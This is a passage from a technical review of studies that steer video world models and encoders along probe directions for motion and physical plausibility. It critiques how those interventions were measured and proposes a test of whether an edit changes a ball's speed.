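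The edit carries a directional signal, but the last row shows that it also disrupts the generation. A push towards the left should not change the direction of a ball already rolling left, yet in Open-Sora two thirds of these clips no longer showed a clear roll to the left. None rolled right. They had become unclassifiable because the ball's path was unsteady or the picture was damaged. The study did not compare the edit with random directions of the same size.

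It is also unclear whether the edit changes a velocity. The probe has a separate set of weights for every token, and Wan uses 32,760 tokens per clip. The probe's "right" direction can therefore store where the ball appears in each frame of a right-rolling video, so adding it may just draw a ball on the right-hand side of the later frames. When the team averaged the direction over all tokens, which removes this layout, the edit no longer worked. Fear and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity in Walrus, although their averaged direction kept some of its effect. The October team suggests another explanation, that averaging dilutes the signal at the few tokens covering the ball. The team could not steer speed, gravity or any other quantity.

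### Pushing a plausibility score

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) edited a small 12-layer VideoMAE encoder. Alam fitted a probe for "impossible" to layer 5, with 70% accuracy, and added α times the probe's direction v to every token there. With α = 5, the model's average probability that a video is impossible rose from 0.595 to 1.0. With α = −5, it fell to 0.

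That probability came from the same probe at the same layer, so the edit is mathematically guaranteed to succeed, like an edit just before a linear output layer. If the probe's weights are w, the edit raises its score by α|w| whatever the probe has learned. A probe fitted to random labels would respond in the same way, so the result doesn't show that VideoMAE uses the direction for anything. The edit also doesn't change a predicted motion, because the encoder doesn't generate video, as Alam points out.

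Alam also tried the edit at each layer, and it worked at layers 0 to 5 but never at layers 6 to 11. Edits at layers 6 to 11 couldn't have affected the probe, because it reads layer 5, which is computed before them. Their failure is therefore not evidence, as Alam takes it to be, that the representation of physics is localised in and before the emergence zone. The probe was also almost as accurate at the first layer (69.8%), which gives little sign that an understanding of physics emerges later.

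Esmati and colleagues better separated the intervention from the measurement. They added noise to one block of a generator at a time, let the generator finish the video, and then scored that video with their plausibility probes, so the noise could affect the score only through the finished video. In the smallest Wan model, noise in blocks 3 to 5 of 30 lowered plausibility most, while probes decoded plausibility best around block 22. Adding noise can show that a block matters, but not which quantity it carries.

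### Labels, scores and trajectories

These edits differ most in what the researchers measured afterwards. The table also includes Liu and Chen's velocity edit for comparison, although their small network took numbers as input rather than video.

| Edit | What it changed | Right sign? | Right size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues: direction, video encoders | A score: the angle a probe reads in the edited layer | Yes, in the reading | Within 11.9 degrees of the requested reading, with no motion to compare |
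| *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*: left or right, video generators | A label for the ball's path in the finished video | In 31–45% of clips | Not measured |
| Alam: plausibility, VideoMAE | A score from the probe that supplied the edit | Yes, by arithmetic | No physical size to match |
| Liu and Chen: velocity, two discs | A trajectory over 12 steps | Yes | Within set limits of the simulator, clearly in two of three networks |

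Only the generator edit changed the motion in a video, and it is the best evidence of the three that a video model uses a physical quantity. In that experiment, though, "right" covers every ball that ends up moving mainly to the right, at any speed. Bao did measure the error in predicted frames when applying an energy correction to a network trained on pendulum video, but the correction could have helped even a network that never uses energy.

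The generator study's program already records the ball's position in each sampled frame, which is most of what a test of size would need. If the edit reverses only the direction of motion, the ball should travel as far as it does from the same seed without the edit, but in the opposite direction. In the simulator, a ball rolling at 0.06 metres per second covers 0.20 metres in one of these clips, so an edit that doubles its speed should make it cover 0.41 metres.
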